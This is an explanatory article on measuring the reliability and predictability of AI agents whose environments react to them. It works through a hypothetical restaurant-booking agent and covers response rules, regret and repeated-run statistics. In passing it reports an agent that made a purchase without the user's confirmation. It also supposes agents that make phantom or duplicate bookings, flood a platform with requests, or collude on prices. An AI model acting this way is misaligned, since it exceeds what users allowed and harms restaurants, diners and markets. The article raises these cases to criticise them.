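# Reliability and predictability of AI agents in environments that respond to them

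## What reliability and predictability mean for an AI agent

The reliability of an AI agent is its ability to do a task as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Its predictability is the extent to which anyone can say in advance how it will act or how its work will turn out. Engineers have good methods for measuring both in equipment that operates in a stable setting. But agents that buy, book, trade or edit shared code work in settings that react to them. Sellers change their prices, platforms change their rules, and other people's agents change their tactics. By provoking such changes, an agent can make its own success rate from a fixed test out of date.

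An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions to complete a task, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. A hypothetical booking agent, for example, reserves restaurant tables for its users. A user asks for a table for four on Friday around seven. The agent can search listings, check which tables are free, place or cancel a reservation, and message the restaurant. Its environment is everything it acts on and observes, including the free tables, the platform's limits on how often it may send requests, the restaurant staff, and the other diners and agents who want the same table. The people and other agents whose behavior affects its results are its counterparts. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. Part of that rule may be explicit ("try the nearest restaurant first"), but in an agent that runs on a language model, most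 of it comes from training and nobody has written it down. The booking site is an open platform, a shared setting that agents with different owners can join and leave.

Agents of this kind already do a fair amount of business. ChatGPT gained a booking option on the reservation platform OpenTable on August 10, 2026. The integration accounted for 190,000 seated diners in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenTable’s ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026). Restaurants in Britain were having trouble handling automated requests as Meta launched its personal agent Muse there, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

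### Reliability under given conditions

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets standards for electrical and electronic equipment. The *reliability* entry (2015) in Electropedia, its online vocabulary, defines the term as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". A companion entry, *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;*, expresses this ability as the probability R(t₁, t₂) of performing as required between times t₁ and t₂. NIST, the US standards institute, defines reliability for AI systems in nearly the same words in its AI risk framework.

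Each part of the definition has to be specified before it can be applied to the booking agent. "As required" depends on what counts as failure, and the final outcome may not settle that. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent agent failures a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without the user's confirmation. A booking agent that gets the right table but skips a confirmation step has arguably failed too. The interval can be measured in requests or in time, and on a platform that changes from week to week, being reliable for the next thousand requests is different from being reliable for the next three months. According to the IEC's note, the conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the surrounding environment and maintenance.

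Software engineers describe much of a program's operating conditions with an operational profile, the mix of demands they expect in use. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defined it as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Testers draw test cases in those proportions and count failures until they can state, with a given confidence, that the failure rate is low enough.

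The profile matters because a fault causes a failure only when someone's use of the program triggers it, so two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of what is prevented by fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

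An agent's overall success rate is the weighted sum S = Σ pₖqₖ, where pₖ is the share of requests of kind k and qₖ is the agent's success rate on that kind. Suppose the booking agent succeeds on 98 percent of requests for quiet weekday tables and 60 percent of requests for Friday tables at popular restaurants. If 80 percent of a user's requests are for weekday tables and the rest are for Friday tables, the overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 90.4 percent. If only 30 percent are for weekday tables, it is 71.4 percent. In practice nobody knows the shares exactly. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates them from usage logs and keeps a range of possible sets of shares, because a small log rarely justifies settling on one.

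A longer log reduces that uncertainty, but not if the profile changes in response to the agent. Musa and Ackerman's article gives three models of how failures accumulate, all of which assume a fixed profile. In the simplest, the software doesn't change either, failures arrive at a constant rate λ, and the chance of running for a time τ without one is e^(−λτ). At 0.1 failures an hour, the chance of running ten hours without a failure is about 37 percent. Their example is the software inside a computer terminal, for which the assumption seems fair.

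If popular restaurants notice that agents are taking their Friday tables, they may hold half of those tables back for people who telephone. The agent's success rate on Friday requests might then fall from 60 to 30 percent. Overall success would drop from 90.4 to 84.4 percent for the user with mostly quiet requests, and from 71.4 to 50.4 percent for the other user. The agent has not changed, and rerunning the original test would still give the original figures. The profile of requests can also change, because users who find that the agent works may start asking it for harder tables. If Friday requests go from 20 to 40 percent of the mix, success falls from 90.4 to 82.8 percent even if the restaurants change nothing. In both cases, the original claim about the agent's success rate holds only for the earlier conditions.

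Researchers disagree about whether the classical definition survives this. Rabanser and colleagues hold that it does not transfer directly to agents, because failure is ambiguous, the range of demands is open-ended, and the operating conditions shift as software, data and user behavior drift. They measure aspects of an agent's behavior instead. Zhao argues that the concepts still apply and only the modeling gets harder. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Rabanser and colleagues also want formal operating conditions eventually and mainly think that measurement can't wait for them. Zhao's position seems more useful for an agent on an open platform, because it forces anyone claiming reliability to state the conditions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats reliability as a bounded claim that a material change can void or narrow, such as a model update,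 new tools, expanded credentials or weakened controls. Those changes are all on the side of the agent and its operator, so the list would also have to include changes in the environment, such as the restaurants' decision to hold back tables.

### Changes the agent causes and changes it does not

Exogenous change is change that would have happened without the agent, such as a restaurant closing for repairs or a holiday filling every table in town. Endogenous change comes from the agent's own behavior or from reactions to it. Much of the writing on reliability deals only with exogenous change. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, name the unpredictable environment as the main threat to an agent in operation and propose a detector for inputs unlike those the agent learned from. Such a detector might well flag a sudden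 shortage of Friday tables, but it would not show the operator whether the agent had caused the shortage, and the remedy depends on the cause. Retraining on the new data is sensible if the cause is a holiday, but if restaurants are trying to keep agents out, they may respond to the retrained agent with new barriers.

Endogenous change consists of the agent's own effects and the effects of counterparts. When the booking agent takes the last table at seven, its own effect is to leave one fewer table for its next user. A test environment can reproduce that with a simple list of tables, but the list can't reproduce an effect of counterparts, such as the restaurant's decision to hold tables back next week.

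Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, express the difference in the notation of Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. Taking the last table changes the state but not P. Once counterparts adapt, the probabilities depend on the agent's policy π, and P becomes P_π. Trivedi and colleagues call this shift endogenous non-stationarity, a term they use only when other agents' adaptation causes it.

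Whether a change is exogenous or endogenous can depend on whether "the agent" means one copy or all of them, so anyone classifying changes has to specify which first. If a platform bans all bots because thousands of them swamped it, the ban is exogenous for one user's copy of the booking agent, which produced a tiny part of the traffic and without which the ban would still have come, but endogenous for the company that runs half of the bots.

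### How people, institutions and algorithms adapt

Trivedi and colleagues divide the adapting parties into people, institutions and other algorithms. People adapt when they work out, or think they have worked out, how a system treats them. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports earlier research in which TikTok users followed accounts and shared posts to steer what the recommendation algorithm showed them and others. A follow then signals something slightly different from what it did in the algorithm's training data, which can make the algorithm less accurate. Restaurateurs can respond more directly. According to Faisal's *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (2026), Dave Strauss, co-owner of the restaurant Bouchon Racine, told a booking bot that had telephoned him never to call again.

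Institutions adapt by changing rules or enforcing them. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book sought-after tables, and by October 2026 Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, was asking how that affected the newer AI apps. Platforms can act without waiting for a legislature. 曾 (2026), in *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程*, a Taiwanese article that promotes a booking service, recounts how the reservation platform Resy temporarily suspended an investor's account after his AI tool sent it about 200 requests an hour for a table at one New York restaurant. The source is weak, but the case illustrates endogenous change, since the tool's own requests led to the suspension.

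The best evidence concerns algorithms other than AI agents. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommendation algorithm learned from the changed behavior and rearranged their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended, which nobody had intended. Because the experiment was randomized, it provides strong evidence that the campaign caused the lasting rise in engagement. The role of the algorithm's learning is a well-supported inference from how exposure and content categories shifted.

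These parties also change at different speeds. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can update a model in days, while an organization may need months to change a policy, and laws and habits can take years. A two-week trial of the booking agent might therefore reveal a rival agent's new tactics but end before the restaurants introduce new rules.

### Three senses of predictability

Two AI agents can be equally reliable but not equally predictable, even in an environment that does not react to them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 percent of their journeys. For one, success depends almost entirely on the bends in the road, so a passenger can look at the map and decide whether to get in. Two others fail in no simple pattern, so they are not much use to a careful passenger.

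People use "predictable" in three senses when they discuss agents. Rabanser and colleagues mean self-assessment, the agent's ability to recognize when it is likely to fail. They compare the agent's stated confidence with how often it succeeds, and the agreement between the two is called calibration. Others may mean that an outsider can forecast the agent's actions. A platform operator or regulator may care most about forecasting the outcome for the whole platform, such as how many diners get a table and how many tables stay empty.

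An agent can easily have predictable behavior without accurate confidence estimates, or the reverse. A booking agent might follow a fixed script, asking for the user's favorite restaurant at nine every morning, when new tables appear, and then working down a list. Anyone who has seen the list can predict what it will do. But if it reports 90 percent confidence in each request and gets the table half the time, its stated confidence is no guide to its success. Another agent might vary its choice of restaurants and the wording of its messages so much that nobody could predict its next step, yet still succeed on 70 percent of the requests to which it gives a 70 percent chance. A user would have good reason to prefer the second agent. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues similarly that, because novelty is part of the value of generative systems, it makes more sense to forecast their performance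 or safety than their full behavior.

The outcome for the platform can be the easiest thing to forecast. If 2,000 users want a table at seven on Friday and the platform has 400, then 400 of them will get one, whatever the agents' policies are. This holds as long as every booking is genuine and the restaurants keep offering the same tables.

Trivedi and colleagues open their paper with an imagined evening on which neither condition holds. Three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users, the restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms follow the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done what its objective required. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) describes the same mechanism in general terms, explaining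 that agents that adapt to one another in a shared environment can produce results none of them was built to produce, even when each behaves as intended. Knowing each agent's policy would help a forecaster, but the forecaster would also need to know how each party responds to the others. Trivedi and colleagues think the general kind of response is predictable but the details are uncertain, so it remains an open question how much can be forecast.

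The same reactions can make an agent's self-assessment inaccurate. Suppose the agent with the accurate 70 percent figure learned it from restaurants that put all their tables online. If half of those restaurants go back to taking Friday bookings by telephone, its figure for Fridays will be too high, and it may keep reporting 70 percent until it has seen enough bookings fail to correct the figure.

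## Stating a reliability claim: what has to be held fixed

A reliability claim is a statement that a named agent succeeds at a named task at a stated rate, under stated conditions, over a stated period. "The booking agent gets the table 95 percent of the time" gives only the rate. Anyone testing or relying on the claim also has to know which version of the agent it covers, what counts as success, what state the platform starts in, who the counterparts are and how they respond, how many people use the same agent, and how long the figure should hold.

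*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives banks a draft template for reliability claims. It defines a claim's scope by the agent's degree of autonomy, its operating domain, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The claim lapses once the agent operates outside any of these. Neither this scope nor the template's list of changes that void a claim covers how outsiders respond to the agent, so a claim about an agent on an open platform needs to cover those responses too.

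### The agent, its task and its starting state

An agent's version includes its harness (or scaffold), the software that gives the language model its tools, selects the text it works from and turns its output into actions. The harness can change the success rate a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the software tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardized harness and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). A success rate reported with only a model's name may therefore not apply to someone else's agent built on that model. A product's name isn't enough either, because companies change the harness between releases, and *Claw-Eval* (2026) points out that after such an update nobody can reproduce the product's earlier scores. The banking template asks for the model and its version,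 the harness and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the hosting, the responsible owner and the date on which all of these applied.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how leaderboards are affected when the claim is vague on this point, using 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks. The paper uses "reliability" to mean the stability of a ranking rather than an agent's success rate. It calculates this as signal / (signal + noise), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark for complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models regardless of harness.

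Testing on more tasks hardly helps with this. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, infinitely many similar tasks would raise the figure for models only from 0.148 to 0.153. Averaging over tasks removes noise from the choice of tasks, but some noise arises because models suit some harnesses better than others, and that noise shrinks only when testers add harnesses. The same applies to counterparts. Ten thousand more runs against a recording of last month's restaurants would give a very precise success rate for those restaurants, but wouldn't measure how well the agent does with restaurants that behave differently.

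The success criterion can go wrong in less obvious ways. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) studied the τ-bench family of customer-service tests, in which one language model plays the customer while the agent tries to solve the customer's problem within company rules. In 24.4 percent of the episodes counted as successes, the simulated customer had broken its own instructions. The most common violation overall was volunteering information before the agent asked for it, which spared the agent part of its job. In one case, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode but the phone stayed in it, and the episode still passed. A language model graded these violations with only light human checking, so the percentage is approximate, but the agent clearly got credit for some tasks that were easier than intended.

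Suppose the booking agent's only criterion is that a reservation exists at the right time. An agent that reserves three tables and cancels two at the last minute would get a perfect score, but it would also give restaurants a good reason to block agents. A loose criterion can therefore miss conduct that later lowers the success rate. The banking template sets minimum requirements for conduct, and if an agent fails one of them, the claim fails however high the agent's average is. For the booking agent, such requirements might be that it never books without confirmation and never holds duplicate tables.

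Starting states are the conditions at the beginning of a run, such as which tables are free, how far ahead the user is booking, and the platform's record of the agent's account. Many tests reset the environment before each run and use counterparts that do not adapt. The success rate in such a test is the agent's baseline reliability. The reset erases the effects of the agent's earlier runs, including any cancellations and complaints on its account. If one table is free at seven, the agent can book that same table in each of a hundred runs. If the claim doesn't specify the starting state, a reader can't tell whether the figure describes the agent's first day on the platform or its hundredth.

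### Counterparts, share of use and time

Even counterparts that never adapt can change the result. Jain and Sandhu tested the same agent (GPT-5.5) on the same 375 tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. Across seven simulated customers, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent. Each task ran only once per customer, so some of the spread is due to chance, but probably not most of it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a difference of nearly 9 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulated users volunteered more information and objected less often when something went wrong. A success rate reported without a description of the counterparts therefore applies only to the ones used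 in the test.

If the counterparts do adapt, the claim has to include their response rule, which specifies how they and the platform change their behavior as a function of what the agent does. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, writes the rule as a fixed function R of the agent's last m policies, so that the counterparts' behavior in round t is

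gₜ = R(πₜ₋ₘ₊₁, …, πₜ).

If each round is a week and restaurants look at four weeks of bookings when they decide how many tables to hold back, m is 4. Once the agent has kept the same policy π for four weeks, the restaurants' behavior is R(π, π, π, π) and stays the same until the agent's policy changes. A much rougher rule, such as "restaurants hold back half of their Friday tables once agents take more than a third of them," can still be useful, because a tester can implement it and a critic can dispute it.

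How much anyone can know about the response rule depends on who controls the counterparts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent, shared environments in which several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that governs every agent can look up how they will respond, but a company whose agent uses a public booking site has to estimate or assume the response rule. It should tell readers of its reliability claim which it did.

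Share of use is the fraction of a platform's participants who use the same agent or close copies of it. It can limit success even if nobody changes their behavior. Suppose a restaurant releases 40 tables at nine in the morning and the agent always books before anyone else. Up to 40 users will all get a table, but with 80 users the success rate can't exceed 50 percent. A trial with ten volunteers would show a 100 percent success rate and wouldn't reveal the problem. Making a separate claim for each user's copy doesn't solve this. The banking template has the same problem when a bank's staff build many agents on one internal platform, because a fault in a shared component appears in all the agents at once but in none of their individual profiles.

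A time window sets the period a claim should hold for. Rabanser and colleagues note that testers cannot tell from a benchmark score whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, and they want evaluations rerun at regular intervals. In the banking template, a claim expires after a set period, or sooner if a material change voids it. When counterparts respond to the agent, the window also needs a starting date. The agent may do much better in its first week, before rivals have noticed anything, than in its third month, and a company that doesn't have to give dates can keep quoting the first week's results.

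### One agent with three success rates

In an invented example, a company tests its booking agent on a recording of the platform, and the agent succeeds on 95 percent of requests. The success rate is 82 percent on the live platform after rival agents have adapted, and 60 percent when half of all users have the agent. The agent's version, the task and the success criterion are the same in all three cases.

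| | 95 percent | 82 percent | 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | September's listings, reset before each request | The live platform as earlier requests left it | The live platform as earlier requests left it |
| Counterparts | A replay of what they did in September | Rivals that adjust to the agent's last four weeks | Rivals that adjust to the agent's last four weeks |
| Share of use | One copy | 1 percent of users | 50 percent of users |
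| Time window | September | Three months, starting once rivals have adapted | Three months, starting once rivals have adapted |

All three figures can be true. The 95 percent is baseline reliability, and the other two are closed-loop reliability, which testers measure while counterparts and the platform respond to the agent. An early user would want to know the 82 percent figure. An investor whose business plan assumes that half the city will use the agent should ask about the 60 percent, and so should the users who would join under that plan. The 95 percent is still useful to the company's engineers, who can rerun the same recording after every update to check that they haven't broken anything.

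### Static and dynamic evaluation

Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a pair (D, μ). D is a test distribution over trajectories, which are the sequences of situations, actions and reactions that can occur in a run. The scoring rule μ turns the agent's behavior into a number. An evaluation is static if D is fixed independently of the agent's policy π, and dynamic if D depends on π (written D_π) because counterparts update their own policies in response to the agent's behavior.

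Read literally, this would make almost any interactive test dynamic, since a trajectory includes the agent's own actions. The distinction therefore has to rest on the clause about counterparts updating their policies. A test with a simulated customer is static because the customer follows the same instructions in every run, even though its answers depend on the agent's questions. The test remains static if the testers add many more tasks and a wider range of customers.

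A dynamic evaluation is harder to design. Trivedi and colleagues say the counterparts must adapt strategically rather than at random, and testers must decide how many levels of prediction to model, since rivals may be predicting an agent that is predicting them. Testers must also say which equilibrium, or settled pattern of behavior, their score describes, and make scores comparable across runs and populations. Trivedi and colleagues believe no existing method meets all of these requirements.

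They define the train-test-deploy gap as

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π).

J is the agent's expected total reward. J_train uses the environment's behavior in historical data, and J_deploy uses its behavior once others have responded to the agent. If a successful booking earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected reward per request is the success rate. The booking agent's success rate falls by 13 points between the recording and the live platform, which would be its gap if the rivals' adaptation caused the whole drop.

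In practice, the drop from test to live results probably wouldn't equal the gap, because it may also include exogenous change, such as a busy holiday season, and the agent's own effects, such as tables that its earlier users took. The further 22-point drop when half of users have the agent comes at least partly from copies taking one another's tables, which requires no adaptation. An operator who subtracts live results from test results therefore gets an upper estimate of the gap if the other causes lower live results, and a lower estimate if they raise them. A more accurate estimate requires a controlled comparison.

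### When improvement in the test does harm

Trivedi and colleagues also make the stronger argument that training an agent to do better on historical data can make it do worse in deployment. They call a family of policies self-undermining at a given setting of the agent's adjustable parameters θ if the adjustment to θ that raises J_train fastest lowers J_deploy. The condition is ∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0, where the gradients are with respect to θ.

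Their proof sketch uses the chain rule from calculus. If θ is a single parameter, a small increase in it changes performance in deployment by

dJ_deploy/dθ = ∂J_deploy/∂θ + Σⱼ (∂J_deploy/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ).

The first term is the effect of the change if no counterpart responds. The sum covers all counterparts j, multiplying how far each one's policy πⱼ moves in response by how much each unit of movement helps or hurts the agent. Suppose θ is the number of times per minute that the booking agent checks for free tables, and each additional check raises its success rate by 2 points if the restaurants do nothing. If the restaurants respond by holding back another 3 percent of their tables, and each percent lowers the success rate by 1 point, the total effect is 2 − 3 = −1, so users see a loss of 1 point even though the engineers saw a gain of 2 in the test.

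This argument assumes that counterparts choose their best response to the agent, that their response changes smoothly as the agent changes, that the improvement would be real if nobody responded, and that the responses harm the agent enough to outweigh the direct gain. Very little remains to prove after these assumptions, so the mathematics is useful mainly for identifying what someone would have to measure on a given platform. They would have to measure the direction of the response as well as its strength, because a strong response doesn't offset the gain unless it harms the agent.

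If the restaurants in the example held back only 1 percent more tables for each additional check, the total effect would be 2 − 1 = +1. The gap between test and deployment would widen with every improvement, but users would still be better off. Trivedi and colleagues accept that responses to weak agents may be small, but expect stronger agents to provoke stronger reactions. This is plausible where the agent gains at others' expense, but they don't show that it holds in general.

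Adaptation can also help the agent. Restaurants that like the extra business might put more tables online or offer agents a proper booking interface. If each additional check led them to release another 1 percent of their tables, the total effect would be +3 points. The gap would then be negative, and the baseline figure from the static test would be a cautious estimate of the agent's success. That estimate would still depend on the restaurants' goodwill, which they could withdraw if a new version of the agent behaved worse.

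Trivedi and colleagues give an example that fits this case better than it fits their proof: pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Each seller earns more because the other sellers' algorithms have adapted, and customers pay higher prices. A seller who measured only its own algorithm's success would find excellent closed-loop reliability, even though the outcome for the market is poor.

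### Four definitions of success

Let V(π, g) be the agent's success rate when it follows policy π and the counterparts behave in manner g. A claim can then refer to any of four quantities:

- Success in a frozen environment is V(π, g₀), where g₀ is the counterparts' behavior at some past date.
- Success under a stated response rule is V(π, R(π)), where R(π) is how the counterparts behave once they have adjusted to π.
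- Worst-case success is the minimum of V(π, g) over every g in a set G of allowed responses.
- Long-run success is the limit of the average success rate over T rounds as T grows, if there is such a limit.

Frozen success is the easiest to measure and the only one that another tester can reproduce exactly. Success measured under a stated response rule is more relevant, but if the rule is wrong, the figure may be wrong by any amount.

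A worst-case claim requires predicting only what the counterparts won't do. Suppose that rivals follow the assumed rule, share of use stays at or below 50 percent, and success falls steadily as share of use rises. The booking agent's worst case is then 60 percent. If the allowed responses also include a platform ban on all agents, the worst case is zero, and the claim is true but useless. The worst case depends on which responses the claimant includes in G, and that choice needs as much evidence as a response rule would. For instance, a platform's contract with the company might rule out a ban for a year.

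Assuming the worst is also unrealistic for many counterparts. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) treats two kinds of opponent as special cases of a response rule: one that always minimizes the agent's return, and one that does what is best for itself, like the follower in a Stackelberg game, where one side commits to a strategy and the other reacts. A rival trying to book the same table may come close to the first kind. A restaurant is more like the second, since it wants to fill its seats and has no interest in making the agent fail. Knowing what counterparts want can therefore narrow the set of plausible responses considerably.

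Long-run success equals success under the stated rule if the agent and the rule never change, each round starts afresh, and the counterparts' memory is limited. The first few rounds may differ, but their effect on the average disappears over a long enough period. If any of these conditions fails, the two success rates can differ, and behavior may never settle or may have more than one possible stable pattern. The long run may also be longer than the period that matters to users. If the agent's share of use grows over a year and its success rate falls in a straight line from 82 to 60 percent, success averages 71 percent that year, but someone who uses the agent only in January gets a rate close to 82 percent.

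### Regret when the other side reacts

None of these four quantities shows whether a different strategy would have done better. Researchers in online learning measure that with regret. They study algorithms that make repeated choices and learn from the results, and they define regret as the algorithm's losses minus those of the best alternative, usually a single action repeated throughout. When counterparts react, regret depends heavily on what the comparison holds fixed.

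Let fₜ be the loss in round t, which may depend on all of the agent's actions so far, X₁ to Xₜ. Ordinary regret (leaving out the averaging over chance) is

Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min_y Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y).

The comparison replaces the agent's current action with y but keeps its real history, so the counterparts go on reacting to what the agent actually did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this describes an impossible situation, in which the agent secretly plays one sequence while its opponent responds to another. They propose policy regret instead:

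Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

Here the alternative action replaces the whole history, and the counterparts' reactions change with it.

They prove that the two measures can give completely different results. In their construction, the first action incurs no loss, but if it was a particular bad one, every later round incurs a loss of 1 whatever the agent does. Suppose the booking agent floods the platform with requests on its first day, gets its table, and finds its account blocked for the next 99 days. On each of those days no alternative would have worked, so its ordinary regret is zero. Its policy regret is 99, because an agent that had never flooded the platform would have booked a table every day. A company that monitored only ordinary regret would conclude that its agent was doing as well as the platform allowed.

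No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory, since one early mistake may count forever. If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the algorithm can repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and learn only from the block's average loss. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Testers can likewise keep one version of an agent in place for longer than its environment's memory. If restaurants decide on their Friday tables from the last four weeks of bookings, a company that releases a new version of its agent every week will never find out how any single version performs once the restaurants have adjusted to it.

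Ordinary regret can also make a good strategy look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a player earns ½ for repeating its last two actions, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and 0 whenever its last two actions differed. Someone who repeats one action for 100 rounds earns about 50, and nobody can do noticeably better, because a round that pays 1 is always followed by a round that pays 0. Yet this player's ordinary regret is about 50, because switching would have paid 1 instead of ½ in each round. Similarly, an agent that has kept up a good relationship with a restaurant could look wasteful by this measure, which leaves out the later effects of breaking the relationship.

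The same paper also shows when the distinction matters less. A learning algorithm is stable if a few changes in the other side's recent actions barely alter its behavior. If both sides use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, both also have low policy regret. Two pricing algorithms that adjust a little each day might meet these conditions. A platform that suspends accounts for exceeding an hourly request limit is not stable, because one extra request can trigger a suspension.

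### If everything moves

On an open platform, the conditions change whenever the agent acts, so an unqualified success rate can fairly be criticized as undefined. But the conditions can include a response rule, which makes reliability a property of the agent and the rule together. V(π, R(π)) is then a definite number, even though the counterparts change their behavior in response to the agent.

The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Nguyen-Tang and Arora study what a learner needs to find a good policy against an opponent that adapts. If the opponent's rule can change arbitrarily from round to round, the learner may need an exponential number of rounds, even if the opponent ignores everything the learner does. Even against an opponent with a fixed rule and limited memory, the learner may have to try every policy separately if two nearly identical policies can get quite different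 responses. With 3 possible actions in each of 10 situations at each of 5 steps, there are 3⁵⁰ policies, which is more than 10²³. Learning becomes feasible when similar policies are also sure to get similar responses. Arora's 2026 paper extends this result to agents that see only part of what is going on, with average policy regret per round shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

To measure only one fixed agent, it is enough that the response rule stays the same, the counterparts' memory is shorter than the trial, and the trial is long enough to average out chance. These are still substantial assumptions about restaurants, and nobody can confirm them from a recording of the platform.

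Stating a reliability claim can also change the conditions it assumes. Trivedi and colleagues note that people may adapt to a prediction about them, so the prediction can influence the outcome. If the company advertises an 82 percent success rate, more diners will sign up, share of use will rise, and the success rate may fall as a result. The company could estimate that effect and include it in the response rule, but competitors may then respond to the new estimate, and the analysis has to stop at some point.

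The practical solution is to state the assumptions in the claim. The company might say that version 3.2 of its agent will get the requested table, with the user's confirmation, on 82 percent of requests through the end of March, provided that rivals react only to the agent's last four weeks of behavior and that no more than 1 percent of the platform's users have the agent. If the company is the only seller, it can check that share from its own records. It can also look for signs that rivals or restaurants have started to react in new ways. If the share reaches 5 percent in February, the claim no longer applies, even if the success rate that week is still 82 percent.

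## Measuring a baseline with repeated runs

Suppose the booking agent succeeds on 95 percent of requests in a September test and 93 percent in October, after some restaurants have changed how they release tables. Those changes may have caused the drop, but an agent's score usually varies between runs even when nothing around it changes. Before testers can attribute a drop to the environment's response, they need to measure this variation by running the test repeatedly and resetting the environment each time.

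In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for coding agents. They ran three models in two harnesses, at two settings for randomness, ten times each on the 500 software repairs of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always pick its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. Two temperature-zero runs, for example, produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed in a phrase. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory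 and solved the task.

Smaller changes take more runs to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about 15.7σ²/δ² runs of the whole benchmark for each version of the agent, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues observed a typical σ of 1.5 points, at which a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per version and a 1-point difference takes 36. A single run of each is often enough for a 10-point difference. The booking agent's drop from 95 to 82 percent would therefore be obvious, but the first signs of adaptation are likely to be smaller.

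### Succeeding every time

To measure whether an agent can repeat a success, researchers use pass^k, the probability that it succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. An average success rate doesn't show this. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. For example, four successes in five runs give six all-success pairs out of ten, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut is too high on average because it allows the same run to count twice.

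Imagine two booking agents that both average 80 percent. Agent A has a 0.8 chance on every request. Agent B always succeeds on half of the requests and has a 0.6 chance on the other half. For five attempts,

A: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

B: ½ × 1⁵ + ½ × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.54

B is the better agent for most purposes, because its users can learn which requests are safe and its developers know where to look for faults. Raising the overall average to the fifth power would give 0.33 for both agents, so Milletarì and Kundu calculate pass^k for each task first and then average the results.

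Real agents behave more like B. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average in one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^5 would have been about 0.5 percent, but it was 15.5 percent. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range coding agent five times on 32 test cases, of which 15 always passed, one always failed and 16 varied. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 of those passed every time. With a single run, some of the other 12 would have been recorded as successes, with no sign that they sometimes fail.

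More runs of the same tasks don't make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average success rate over M tasks with N runs each as

(τ² + q/N) / M,

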